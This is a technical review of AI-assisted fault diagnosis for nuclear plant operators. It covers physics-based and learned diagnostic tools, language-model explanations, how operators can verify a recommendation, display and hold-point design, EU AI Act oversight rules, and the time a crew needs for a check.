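Nguyen and colleagues tried the method on recorded data from a pressurised water reactor. The system they studied heats the feedwater on its way to the steam generators. They fitted their models to the part of a plant start-up between 40 and 100 percent power.

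They listed 19 possible faults in two of the heaters and the related sensors. Only seven of these have a unique pattern in their table of signatures. The program identified one heater's inlet temperature sensor as faulty when they added 3 °C to its readings, but it could only narrow the fault to three possible sensors when they added 3 °C at the outlet. They could not build a diagnostic model for two other heaters or the three feed pumps because too many instruments were missing.

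The recorded data also contained a real anomaly. Shortly after the start-up, four residuals showed that both heaters were transferring less heat than the models predicted. The program found two explanations: something had reduced the performance of both heaters, or the total feedwater flow reading was wrong. The researchers considered the first more likely, because a flow instrument would probably not drift for 17 days and then settle. The plant operator confirmed that the heaters were behaving abnormally, but the exact cause remained unclear.

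This is good evidence that the method can find a real problem in a working plant. It is weaker evidence that the method can give fast advice, because the balances ignore rates of change and the team targeted slow deterioration. The result also matters for vetting, because a display that showed only the more likely cause would have hidden from the operator that a feedwater flow instrument might be at fault.

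### Trials with licensed operators

PRO-AID has also supplied the diagnosis for an operator support system in a full-scale control room simulator at Idaho National Laboratory. *Operator Support Technologies for Fault Tolerance and Resilience* (Vilim and Thomas, 2016) describes a trial with operators from the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. The trial concerned the letdown line, which draws off reactor coolant so that the plant can clean it and adjust the amount.

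In a fault similar to the one in the feedwater example, a temperature sensor fails and reads too low, so the controller reduces the cooling water. The line heats up, and after about 60 seconds an automatic system isolates it. According to Vilim and Thomas, PRO-AID alerts the operator three seconds after the failure and identifies the faulty sensor. The operator can then switch the valve to manual and keep the line in service.

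*Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) describes the trial, in which two crews of three licensed operators took part in August 2016. A third crew joined a later study. In 2016 each crew faced the letdown fault on three control boards: a copy of its own analogue board, a digital board, and a digital board with the support system. The researchers left out the functions that would let the procedure software operate equipment because they doubted these were feasible under the regulations.

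The operators liked seeing live plant data beside each procedure step and wanted help with diagnosis, but they did not want the procedure software to act without their permission. Ulrich and colleagues drew only qualitative findings from the 2016 trial, because six people were too few for useful performance statistics. Each crew also faced much the same fault three times, so practice may have improved its later runs. The trial shows that licensed operators could use the system and saw value in it, but not how much faster or more accurate they became.

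### Trained classifiers

Unlike a physics-based program, which starts from equations, a classifier learns from examples. Engineers run a plant simulator through many transients, such as a pump trip or a loss of feedwater, and label each run with its cause. During training, the algorithm adjusts its internal weights until it can assign the right label from the readings alone.

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a long short-term memory network for this task. This type of neural network processes readings in sequence and retains information from earlier ones, so it can take into account how a transient develops. The network receives 33 plant parameters, including thermal power, helium temperature and condenser water level. In a simulator of the HTR-PM600, a Chinese gas-cooled reactor design, it correctly identified a generator's disconnection from an electrical supply bar. The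 researchers report only this one success and give no error rate for the classifier.

They also write that automatic classification eliminates human errors in manual diagnosis. Removing the manual step replaces those errors with the classifier's own. If the network misclassifies the event, the rest of their system retrieves steps for an event that is not happening.

Classifiers have an advantage when the physics is hard to write down or several systems interact. They can also recognise the typical course of a fast transient, for which steady balances are less suitable. But they depend on the examples used to train them. Nguyen and colleagues argue that records of start-ups and normal operation are often too poor for this training, and that purely data-driven methods give more false detections when operating conditions change. They were promoting a rival method, but the problem is real, because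 plants are built to avoid serious faults and so produce few examples of them.

#### Why a high test score may not carry over

Researchers commonly test a classifier on simulated runs excluded from its training. These runs usually come from the same simulator as the training runs and contain the same types of fault, so a high score shows that the classifier can recognise new instances of those faults in that simulator. In a real plant, instruments drift, valves leak slightly, crews take equipment out of service, and two minor faults may occur together.

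The mix of normal and faulty cases also changes between testing and operation. Suppose a classifier judges the plant once a minute and wrongly reports a fault in 0.1 percent of normal minutes. Over a year, it would produce about 526 false reports. If the plant has two real faults of the kind the classifier is meant to detect in that year, almost every report is false. This would not show up in a test set with equal numbers of normal and faulty runs.

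An unfamiliar fault creates a different problem. Many classifiers give each known fault *k* a score *z* and convert the scores into shares that add up to 100 percent:

share of fault *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) ÷ sum of exp(*z*) over all known faults

Suppose the software gives three known faults scores of 4, 1 and 0. The first gets a share of about 94 percent. If an unfamiliar fault produces scores of −6, −9 and −10, the display still shows about 94 percent for the first, because only the differences between the scores count. The figure shows that the first fault fits much better than the other two, but not whether any of them fits well.

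The same difficulty can arise with a language model. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) includes an experiment on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use to compare diagnostic methods. The prompt lists normal operation and five faults, describes the list as complete, and asks the model to choose one. This makes answers easy to score, but in a plant the model would have no way to report a sixth fault.

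#### How software can signal an unfamiliar state

The simplest safeguard compares each reading *x* with the mean and standard deviation of the training data:

distance = |*x* − mean| ÷ standard deviation

If the distance is large, the software can withhold its diagnosis and warn the operator that the plant is outside the conditions it was trained for. This catches extreme readings but can miss unusual combinations of normal readings. In the feedwater fault, a steam flow of 100 and a feedwater flow of 100 are each normal, and the level may still be within its usual range. But it is abnormal for the level to keep falling while the two flows appear equal.

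A better check predicts each reading from the others and measures how far the prediction is off. The 2020 control system has a component for a related purpose, which *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* calls a discrepancy checker. It continuously compares the state of the reactor with the output of the digital twins. When the pattern of residuals matches no known fault, a physics-based program can report an inconsistency without naming a cause.

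Every such check needs a threshold. If it is too tight, the software withdraws its advice during ordinary changes of power, and if it is too loose, the software keeps diagnosing faults that were absent from its training data. Engineers can set the threshold by withholding entire types of fault from training and then counting how often the software flags them as unrecognised. The check will still miss some unfamiliar faults because they look like familiar ones. For example, two level channels that stick at the same time produce the same residuals as a leak.

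### Language models that explain or retrieve

The software can use a language model at several steps. The risk is smallest when the model only puts a finished diagnosis into words, and is greater when it interprets the readings itself.

#### Explaining a physics-based diagnosis

In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to PRO-AID. They worried that GPT-4 might invent facts about the plant, so they placed a separate program between the two. The program stores the links between faults, residuals, components and sensors, and gives GPT-4 the information relevant to each question. They would have had to select information anyway, because the version of GPT-4 they used could process only about 12 pages of text at a time.

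Researchers tested the system on a liquid-sodium loop at Argonne. The facility's staff added 10 °C to one thermocouple's reading. About a minute later, five residuals were statistically significant, and their pattern matched a fault in that thermocouple alone. GPT-4 named the right sensor, listed the readings used to calculate each residual, and explained that the other faults would have produced different patterns.

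When Dave and colleagues asked GPT-4 about a healthy thermocouple, it described the readings as increasingly inconsistent and then concluded that the thermocouple was operating normally. The conclusion was correct, but the reasons hardly support it. An operator who judged a diagnosis by its explanation could reject a correct one or accept a wrong one. The researchers present one injected fault and a few sample answers, and they report no trial with control room operators.

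The language model may also help to build the diagnostic model before any fault occurs. Argonne National Laboratory now uses a model that can read images to convert piping diagrams into PRO-AID's input files. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) uses language models to build a functional model of a system and to answer questions about it, with a nuclear plant's auxiliary feedwater system as the case study. Building models this way saves expert labour. But if the software misreads a drawing and places a flow meter on the wrong pipe, the program will produce clear explanations based on an incorrect plan of the plant. Engineers have time to check the plan in advance, but operators would not have time to check it during a fault.

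#### Interpreting live readings

The language model has a larger role in a test loop at Texas A&M University. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes software that combines live measurements with the predictions of a digital twin and sends both to GPT-4o. The measurements include temperatures, pressures, flows, pump speed and control rod position. The language model compares actual with expected behaviour and comments on what may happen next.

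Here the digital twin simulates the physics, but the language model determines which differences matter. The developers set the model's randomness low to make its answers more consistent, but it may then repeat the same error every time the operator asks.

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* concludes that the language model can improve operators' decisions without replacing their judgement, but it mainly validates how the model combines sensor data with the twin's predictions. Testing whether the model's comments improve decisions would require comparing operators working with and without them.

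#### Finding the procedure

*NuHF-Claw* passes the classifier's result to software that retrieves the matching emergency procedure and maps its steps to buttons and menus on the control screens. Because of this map, a language model can propose only steps that correspond to real paths through the interface. Another part of the system simulates how long an operator would need for the steps, and a language model estimates how likely the operator is to make a mistake.

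A "safety gate" then combines the estimates. When the risk is low, the system may help the operator find the right screen. When the risk is high, it may only suggest an action and explain the risk, and a person must approve the action. The gate's inputs cover the operator's workload, confusion, time and likely errors, but not the probability that the classifier has named the wrong event. The gate could therefore rate the risk as low for a calm operator with plenty of time, even if the wrong procedure is on the screen.

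Speed is another limitation. Xiao and colleagues report that the language model's risk assessment takes up to 150 seconds, while the letdown fault in the Idaho simulator would have been over in 60 seconds. They list shorter delays as future work.

There is little evidence from human participants. Xiao and colleagues report recruiting three graduate students in nuclear science, who each spent 20 to 40 minutes on shutdown procedures and together produced about three hours of data. Three sessions of that length would total at most two hours, so the six participants mentioned in the discussion of the results would fit better. No licensed operators took part. The study compared simulated task times and workload with the students' own, but did not measure whether the system's recommendations made decisions safer.

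### What plants use in 2025 and 2026

The AI that companies describe in public mostly works with documents. In March 2025, according to the agendas of the NRC's AI meetings, the reactor developer TerraPower presented a document search tool, and in March 2026 the Electric Power Research Institute reported on a virtual assistant for the nuclear industry. Other talks in 2026 covered a pilot project called RegCheckr and AI-assisted engineering at Constellation, which operates nuclear plants. The agendas show only what companies chose to present, and some of these tools may still be trials.

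Maintenance is the other main area. Plants file condition reports on everything from broken office chairs to leaking pipes, and experienced staff spend many hours sorting them. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, an undated article, describes MIRACLE, an Idaho National Laboratory tool that reads these reports and ranks them by importance. Its developer Ahmad Al Rashdan says it outperformed people in every test, but the article gives no figures.

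The NRC's *Exploring Advanced Computational Tools and Techniques with Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* noted in 2022 that some plants were trying a new, data-based way to monitor how well their maintenance works. The agency's resident inspectors therefore had to understand the software behind it.

Some engineering tools deal more directly with the reactor core. At the March 2025 meeting, Westinghouse presented a machine learning program that helps engineers choose how to arrange the fuel. Its output could affect how the reactor behaves, but engineers can analyse an arrangement long before anyone loads the fuel.

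Advice during operation is rarer. Craig Primer of Idaho National Laboratory told Reuters Events that the industry uses AI to alert operators to conditions, much as a car warns its driver of a possible collision. He also said that AI would not be used for safety-related functions. Such an alert covers only detection, and the crew still diagnoses the problem and chooses how to act.

Software that goes further and recommends control actions appears in the public record mainly as research. In September 2025 Argonne, Sandia National Laboratories and the NRC presented a trial safety analysis of condition monitoring by machine learning, and they discussed a draft report on it in March 2026. No talk title at the NRC's meetings from March 2025 to March 2026 mentions a system in an operating plant's control room that diagnoses faults and recommends actions. This is weak evidence that no such system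 is in use, but it is consistent with the last reported status of the Idaho and Argonne system. *Staying Ahead of the Curve* (2024), from the US Department of Energy research programme NEUP, reports that the next step was to load the system onto a power plant's computer for a test, that utilities had shown interest, and that the main hurdle was validating the system to regulators.

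## How an operator checks a recommendation

Suppose the diagnostic software reports that the feedwater flow instrument reads 30 units too high, and recommends raising the flow. The operator must check this diagnosis before moving the valve, because if a level instrument has failed low instead, the correct response would be to reduce the flow.

### The check, step by step

The operator first reads the recommendation and the reason for it. Several faults could lead to the advice "raise feedwater flow", so he needs the reason to see which one the software has inferred. In this example, the flow instrument reads 100, but the flow calculated from the common feedwater line is only 70, and the steam generator is losing water. He also needs to know which instruments the software used, in this case the flow instruments and two of the three level channels.

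He then looks at instruments that the software did not use. If he only subtracted 70 from 100 again, he would confirm the software's arithmetic but learn nothing new about the plant. Three other readings could expose a wrong diagnosis:

| Reading | Flow instrument 30 too high | Controller's level instrument stuck low | Leak of 20 after the flow instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third level channel | Falling | Rising | Near normal |
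| Feedwater valve, compared with its usual full-power position | More closed | More open | More open |
| Temperature and humidity near the feedwater pipe | Normal | Normal | Rising |
| Correct response | More feedwater | Less feedwater | Find and isolate the leak |

The valve position is especially useful because the two instrument faults move the valve in opposite directions. If the software diagnoses a fault in the flow instrument but the valve is further open than usual, the diagnosis is probably wrong. A change in pump pressure can also move the valve, so the operator should look for a second reading that supports the same conclusion.

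The third level channel matters most when both channels the software used have stuck low. The software would then report a leak, but the operator would find the third channel rising and the air around the pipe normal, which fits a level fault and not a leak. Operators already make such comparisons with ordinary equipment. CNSC, ONR and NRC note that operators trust their panels partly because channel checks and alternate instruments usually make a malfunction easy to spot.

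Next he finds the procedure for the situation. Plants have abnormal operating procedures for disturbances short of an emergency, each with entry conditions for its use. Suppose the procedure is to take the valve to manual and restore the water level using an unaffected channel. This agrees with the recommendation if the flow instrument is faulty. It also protects him if the diagnosis is wrong, because with a good level channel he would add water if the level were low and reduce the flow if it were high.

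Before acting, the operator predicts what he should see. The steam generator needs 100 units of feedwater to match the steam flow, and somewhat more to regain the lost level. The faulty instrument reads 30 units high, so it should show at least 130. If he forgot the error and stopped at a reading of 100, the true flow would still be 70. Adding cooler water can also shrink the steam bubbles in the steam generator, so he should know that the level may dip briefly before it rises.

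Software can help with the prediction. The NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700, 2020), which its reviewers use to judge control room designs, describes a simulation function that lets operators compare possible actions during a transient. The display should mark simulated values, for instance with a blinking symbol, so that nobody mistakes a predicted water level for a measured one. But a simulation that starts from the same false reading as the diagnosis will tend to support that diagnosis.

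The operator then seeks a senior operator's agreement. Section 50.54 does not require this for every valve movement, but a plant's own rules may. The second opinion is more useful if he reports the valve position and the three level readings first, so that the senior operator can reach her own diagnosis. Opening with "The software found a failed flow instrument and I agree" gives her a conclusion to endorse.

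Finally, the operator moves the valve a little and watches the response. A small first step limits the damage if he is wrong, and it also tests the diagnosis. If the third level channel stops falling and begins to recover, he can continue. If that channel was already high and climbs further, he should close the valve again and reconsider whether the level instrument is reading correctly. The test works best when he has stated his prediction aloud beforehand, since it is easy to explain away an unexpected reading afterwards.

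### Conditions for a real check

An operator can go through all these steps and still add no protection. For the check to work, he needs independent evidence, enough understanding to interpret it, the authority to refuse, and a workable alternative.

Without independent evidence, an operator can find a mistake in the software's reasoning but not in its data. If both rely on the same stuck level channel, they will probably make the same error, a problem engineers call dependence. A screen can hide this dependence because a trend graph, a coloured warning and a calculated safety margin look like three pieces of evidence but may all come from one sensor.

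An operator who does not understand a recommendation may notice that two numbers differ but not know which one matters. CNSC, ONR and NRC observe that operators can memorise the logic circuits of conventional equipment and recognise when a circuit misbehaves, but that with many AI systems they can see little of how inputs become outputs. The NRC therefore wants procedure software to analyse steps the way its users do, so that they can judge its advice.

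The operator also has to understand the automatic equipment between him and the plant. The NRC gives the example of a controller that holds the level in a leaking tank. As long as it can pump in enough water, the level stays normal and the operators may not know about the leak. An operator who watched only the level would not discover it until the pump could no longer keep up. If he doesn't understand such effects, he can judge only whether the software's explanation sounds plausible.

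An operator without authority to refuse a recommendation can record that the valve position contradicts the diagnosis, but can't stop the valve from moving the wrong way. The NRC's guidelines call for users to be able to override any information, calculation or assessment from a computer-based procedure. The software may alert users when their actions differ from its evaluation, but the alert should not discourage them, and training should make them willing to go against the software. Formal authority can still be weak in practice. A busy operator has a reason to accept a recommendation if accepting takes one click and refusing takes a written justification.

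An operator with no workable alternative may follow advice he doubts because the water level is still falling. In the feedwater example, he can either control the valve by hand, using the unaffected level channels, or trip the reactor. A trip is costly, but because he has that option, he never has to accept a doubtful recommendation just to protect the core.

Operators also need an alternative that works when the software fails. The NRC asks for backup procedures on paper or in another usable form. It suggests having the computer print a status sheet every minute that lists the open procedures and completed steps, so a crew that loses its screens does not have to reconstruct them from memory.

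### What the display must show

A display supports this check if it gives the operator the material for each step. For the feedwater fault it might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Take the feedwater valve to manual and raise the flow |
| Evidence | Flow instrument reads 100; flow calculated from the common line is 70; level falling on two channels |
| Instruments not used | Third level channel; valve position |
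| Main rival diagnosis | Level instrument failed low |
| Reading that separates them | Valve more closed than usual supports the flow fault; more open supports the level fault |
| Confidence | Flow fault fits all the residuals; rival fits only some |
| Limits of validity | Steady power only; no diagnosis during rapid load changes |
| If refused | Control the level by hand under the abnormal procedure |

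The list of instruments the software did not use is the least common item here and perhaps the most helpful. The NRC already asks for displays that show the inputs automation uses and their quality. An experienced operator could work out from those inputs what the software had left out, but under pressure would benefit from seeing it directly.

The display should report confidence in two parts. The first should show how much better the leading diagnosis fits than its rivals. The second should show whether any known fault fits well and whether engineers have tested the software for the plant's current state. As the earlier classifier example showed, a score can be 94 percent even when the fault is new to the software.

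The NRC suggests a colour code to show operators whether they can rely on the automation. Green would mean that conditions match those the automation was designed for, yellow that they have begun to deviate, and red that operators can no longer rely on it. A code for the feedwater adviser might turn yellow during a change of power, when its mass balances become unreliable. Because the code depends on the software recognising an unfamiliar state, operators still need to compare the recommendation with other instruments when the code is green.

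#### A design from UNIST

Researchers have paid more attention to the accuracy of diagnoses than to their presentation. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) addresses this gap. Cho and Lee, of the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea, contributed the paper to the PSAM 18 conference on safety assessment in July 2026.

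One way to decide what a display should show is to ask what could go wrong in each of the operators' mental tasks. While monitoring the plant, operators might miss an alarm or believe a faulty sensor, so the display should show whether a procedure's entry conditions hold and whether the signals are valid. While assessing the situation, they might confuse one cause with another, so they need the diagnosis and the reasons for it. While planning a response, they might misjudge how long they have, so they need the time remaining before a trip.

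In one design, the screen shows the leading diagnosis in a yellow panel with the number of the matching procedure. When the operator selects it, he sees the rival diagnoses and their confidence levels. If he chooses a rival, the rest of the screen changes to match. A plant diagram colours each system red, orange or yellow according to how much it contributed to the diagnosis. Another panel lists the procedure's entry conditions as true or false and identifies any instruments the software has flagged as faulty. He can open the values and trends behind each item without leaving the screen.

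For the feedwater fault, this would let the operator select "level instrument failed low" and see whether its entry conditions fit better. Few designs make it so easy to explore a second explanation. But he has to click to see the other explanations, and an operator who is satisfied with the yellow panel may never click.

The panel on faulty instruments has a similar weakness. It lists only the faults that the software finds, so a blank panel could mean that every instrument is sound or that the software has missed a failure. The calculated time to a trip can also mislead. If the software used a level instrument stuck at 30 percent, the level would seem steady while the true level rose towards the turbine trip at 78 percent.

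Cho and Lee associate an AI model with every category of information on the screen, including the items meant for verification. If these models share inputs or training data, the panels can be consistent with one another and still all be wrong. The design makes the software's reasoning easier to inspect, but the operator still needs instruments outside the system.

The paper describes an interface but reports no test with operators. Cho and Lee plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure situation awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy. Until then, their claims that the interface reduces mental workload and supports faster judgement are hypotheses.

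### Seeing into the software and seeing through it

Engineers often call a good display "transparent", but they use the word in two opposite senses, which Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) distinguish in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*. "Seeing-into" transparency lets operators observe the automation's goals, activities, inner workings and effects. "Seeing-through" transparency means the automation is so unobtrusive that operators feel they are dealing directly with the process.

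An ordinary feedwater controller in automatic mode comes close to the second kind. The operator watches the water level and rarely thinks about the calculation that moves the valve. This spares him a great deal of detail while the instruments are working, but when one fails, he is judging the state of the steam generator from a false reading.

Skraaning and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX to show how dangerous hidden automation can be. Boeing installed software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated the plane was climbing too steeply. The company left the software out of the flight crew manual and the transition training because it expected the function to work reliably in the background. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor activated the software, and the pilots fought a system they could neither see nor understand.

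The researchers propose a "translucent" middle course, in which operators see enough to follow a simplified rationale without studying the whole algorithm. They do not recommend exposing everything in every case. They point to electronic stability control in cars, which works silently and saves lives, and to a 2009 simulator experiment at Halden in which too much information about automation overloaded operators. A feedwater display that shows inputs, reasons and alternatives but omits a neural network's weights would fit their proposal. The researchers had found no worked-out method for designing such displays.

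To check a recommendation, an operator needs to see which evidence the software used. The operator also needs a way to observe the process without relying on the software. Neither kind of transparency guarantees this independent view.

Trials with licensed crews partly support designs that show operators how the automation is working. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In the first two, crews appeared to perform better when displays showed the activity of controllers, interlocks and other automation that acts on individual components. In the third, dedicated displays showed the activity of software that carried out procedure steps, but the benefit did not reappear.

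There is therefore a stronger case for showing operators more about the feedwater controller than about the software that diagnoses it. But the third study is an imperfect guide to Level 2, because its software controlled the plant and did more than advise. Evidence from outside the industry is also mixed. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of a leading transparency model, mostly in military tasks, and found some gains in performance and trust but inconsistent effects on workload and situation awareness.

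Designers also have to decide who chooses how much detail an explanation gives. The NRC recommends a brief explanation first, with more on request. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but that letting them choose the level of transparency gave no advantage over a fixed level. If this holds in a control room, the display should show the main rival diagnosis from the start and leave only finer detail for the operator to request.

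### Hold points and confirmation in computer-based procedures

Recommendations will often reach operators through a computer-based procedure, which shows the written steps on a screen and may add live plant data. The NRC distinguishes four degrees of automation for the functions of such a system. The operator may perform a function without help, receive advice, share the work with the software, or leave it entirely to the software. One system can combine these degrees. For example, it might check entry conditions automatically, advise on the next step, and leave the operator to control the valve.

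A hold point is a place where the software must stop until a person authorises it to continue. The NRC describes a plant start-up that works this way, which it calls "operation by consent". The operator authorises one sequence of actions, the automation performs it and stops, and the operator verifies the result before authorising the next. At each hold point, the display should show the information the operator needs to decide, the valid options and their implications. The options might include continuing, returning to an earlier task or skipping one.

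The position of the hold points, where the software stops for approval, determines what the operator can still prevent. If the feedwater software moves the valve in one step and then stops, he can only judge a completed action. Useful hold points come before the valve moves and again after a small movement, when he can compare the response with his prediction. In the NRC's alternative, "operation by exception", the software verifies its own work and stops only when it detects something unexpected. It would not stop for a misleading level reading that appeared normal.

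The NRC recommends that users acknowledge procedure steps and recommended transitions, for example by pressing the Return key or clicking an acceptance button. The stated purpose is to keep them aware of the procedure's status. Confirmation is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because a click records that the operator responded but not whether he checked the recommendation.

A designer could make the confirmation more informative by asking the operator to enter the valve position or the third level reading before the hold lifts. The entry would have to come from an instrument that the software cannot read, because otherwise the operator could copy a number from the screen. The check would slow the operator down, and the NRC advises designers to minimise the software's questions to users, so it makes most sense for steps where a wrong action is hard to reverse.

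A similar check can already be done on paper. *AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator trial of procedure automation in which six graduate students circled each action on a card before performing it and marked an X in the circle afterwards. This makes the person commit to an intention before touching the control and return to it once the action is done.

The software in that trial, by contrast, maps each written step to a path through the control screens and can then click the buttons itself, with minimal input from the operator. Xiao and colleagues report much shorter task times. Operators save some of that time by not having to search for the right control, but, as with one-click acceptance, they also lose a chance to notice a mistake. The trial did not test whether people caught wrong instructions, and the prize for the fastest participant would have discouraged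 careful checking.

The software can evaluate a step wrongly even when its data are right. The NRC warns of "underspecified" logic, which leaves out considerations that a person would include. For example, if a step reads "if level is low, raise feedwater flow", the software might test the level on a single channel, while an experienced operator would check whether the other channels agree. The screen would show the step as satisfied, and the operator would have to know that the software had checked only one channel to object.

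The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has a separate standard for these systems, IEEE 1786, which originally classified them into three types. Type 1 displays the procedure much as paper would. Type 2 adds plant data and evaluates the logic of the steps. Type 3 can also send commands to equipment and carry out a series of steps when the operator tells it to. Hold points matter most for Type 3, because in the other two a person has to operate the equipment through separate controls.

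IEEE (2026) upgraded the standard from a "guide", as it was in the 2011 and 2022 editions, to a "recommended practice", which in IEEE's terminology means that it recommends preferred approaches instead of describing good ones. The standard covers the design and use of computerised procedures, but IEEE generally leaves their technical content to others, so a well-designed hold point can still present a badly written step.

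Neither document by itself binds a plant. *Review of the IEEE Standard for Computerized Operating Procedure Systems*, which Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared for the NRC in 2010, supported considering the standard for NRC use. The NRC's own guidelines are criteria for reviewing designs, and its staff may accept a design that departs from them.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The article does not apply to an American plant that uses its software only in the United States, but it may cover similar software at a plant in France or Finland.

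The Act has no general exemption for nuclear power. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of the electricity supply. A feedwater adviser falls under this entry if it is intended as a safety component. The Act's recitals describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function.

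The plant can run without the adviser, so it meets the second half of that description. The first half is harder to judge because it depends on what the adviser is used for. An adviser that helps the crew avoid unnecessary trips mainly protects electricity production. The case for calling it a safety component is much stronger if crews rely on it to keep a steam generator cooling the core during an accident. Document search and office tools would normally fall outside this category.

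Article 6 also exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Software that recommends a specific valve movement seems unlikely to qualify, even if its provider argues that the advice is preparatory because a person makes the decision. The exemption is for systems that do not materially influence that decision.

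Article 14 does not yet apply to these systems. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed the high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already regulates. Systems in service before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. National nuclear regulators can apply their own requirements in the meantime.

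Where Article 14 applies, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

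These provisions match two of the conditions for a real check, understanding and authority, fairly closely. They do not expressly require evidence from instruments the software did not use, or a workable plan for the crew after it refuses a recommendation. A feedwater display could show a clear explanation of its diagnosis and a prominent "reject" button while every reading on the screen came from the same faulty channel. Article 14 does require two people to verify a result before anyone acts on it, but only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data.

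Article 14, the EU's oversight rule, also does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance. Software that moved the feedwater valve by itself could comply if a trained operator could monitor, override and stop it. The rule therefore allows both Level 2 and Level 3.

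## The time a check needs

While an operator compares instruments and asks a colleague to agree, the steam generator keeps losing water. The check helps only if he finishes it and moves the valve before the water level reaches a trip setting. Engineers express this as a margin:

margin = time available − time required

The time available runs from the first sign of a problem until action would come too late. The time required is how long the crew needs to notice the problem, check the recommendation, agree on it and act. If the time required is longer than the time available, the crew cannot check the recommendation in time, however good the instruments are.

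### One recommendation, two faults

Suppose, with invented figures, that a steam generator can lose 10,000 kg of water before the reactor trips, and that the crew needs these times:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice the recommendation | 15 |
| Check it against other instruments and the procedure | 90 |
| Get a senior operator's agreement | 20 |
| Move the valve | 30 |
| Total | 155 |

If the feedwater flow falls short by 25 kg per second, the water lasts 400 seconds and the crew finishes the check with 245 seconds to spare. If the shortfall is 200 kg per second, the water lasts 50 seconds and the crew would finish 105 seconds too late. The crew has time to vet the recommendation only if the shortfall is below about 65 kg per second (10,000 kg ÷ 155 seconds). A calculation like this gives a value to the "reasonable time" for verification that the Canadian, British and American regulators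 left undefined in their four-region model.

The example assumes a constant shortfall, although the ordinary controller would partly correct it as the level fell. It also assumes that the software detects the fault at once. When Argonne's staff altered a thermocouple reading to test PRO-AID, the residuals took about a minute to become significant. The same delay here would leave 340 of the 400 seconds, and in the faster case the reactor would trip before the recommendation appeared.

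### How engineers establish the two times

The NRC (2016) describes a method for timing manual actions that a plant's safety analysis relies on in Chapter 18 of its Standard Review Plan, which its staff use to review licence applications. Opening a feedwater valve to avoid a trip would not normally be one of these actions, because the trip protects the reactor if the operator is late, but engineers can time it the same way.

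The time available comes from an analysis of how quickly plant conditions worsen if nobody acts. To find the time required, analysts list the operators' actions in order and divide them into parts small enough to time, such as acknowledging an alarm or selecting a procedure. They have to include diagnosis and communication, and they may assume only the minimum crew and the instruments that would still work during the event.

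Estimates for each part can come from operating experience, mock-ups, computer models or interviews. Choi, Kang and Jung (2024), for example, interviewed plant operators in South Korea about how long manual actions take after a fire. The NRC warns that estimates based on expert judgement may be biased and that their uncertainty is hard to quantify.

A second group then tests the estimate independently. In a walk-through, operators go through the steps at the panels or a mock-up, which can reveal a control that is hard to reach or a display that lacks a needed value. All of the plant's crews take part in the final test, which runs in real time on a simulator that matches the plant.

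The crews' average time must not exceed the estimated time required, and each crew's own time plus the margin must be less than the time available. The second test is needed because the average can be acceptable even when one crew is too slow. If five crews take 120, 130, 140, 150 and 235 seconds, their average is 155 seconds, which meets an estimate of 155. But if the time available is 250 seconds and the margin is 60, the slowest crew fails because its time plus the margin is 295 seconds.

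If the crews fail, the designers have to change the design or the operating strategy. The NRC says designers should consider automation if no manual strategy works. A plant that passes must keep monitoring its crews, since later changes to equipment, procedures or training, such as adding a diagnostic display, can alter the time they need.

### How much margin is enough

An action can fit within the time available and still fail often. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) covers actions taken outside the control room after a fire. It calls an action feasible if a crew can complete it in time, and reliable only if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions. One success in three attempts shows that an action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

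Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* gives a formula for the probability that a crew responds too late:

*P* = 1 − Φ[ln(*T* ÷ *T*½) ÷ σ]

Here *T* is the time available minus the time needed to move the valve, *T*½ is the median time that crews take to reach a decision, σ measures how widely their times vary, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the feedwater example, *T*½ is 125 seconds. With an invented σ of 0.5, the results are:

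| Shortfall (kg per second) | Time available (seconds) | Margin (seconds) | Probability of being late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | 245 | 1.5% |
| 50 | 200 | 45 | 27% |
| 200 | 50 | −105 | Almost 100% |

In the middle row the margin is positive, yet more than a quarter of responses come too late.

One method the NRC accepts in Chapter 18 is to make the margin as long as the crew would need to recover from any single credible error. If the operator might first select the wrong steam generator's valve and need 60 seconds to notice and correct this, the plan should allow 215 seconds instead of 155. The longer time lowers the largest shortfall the plan can handle from about 65 to 47 kg per second.

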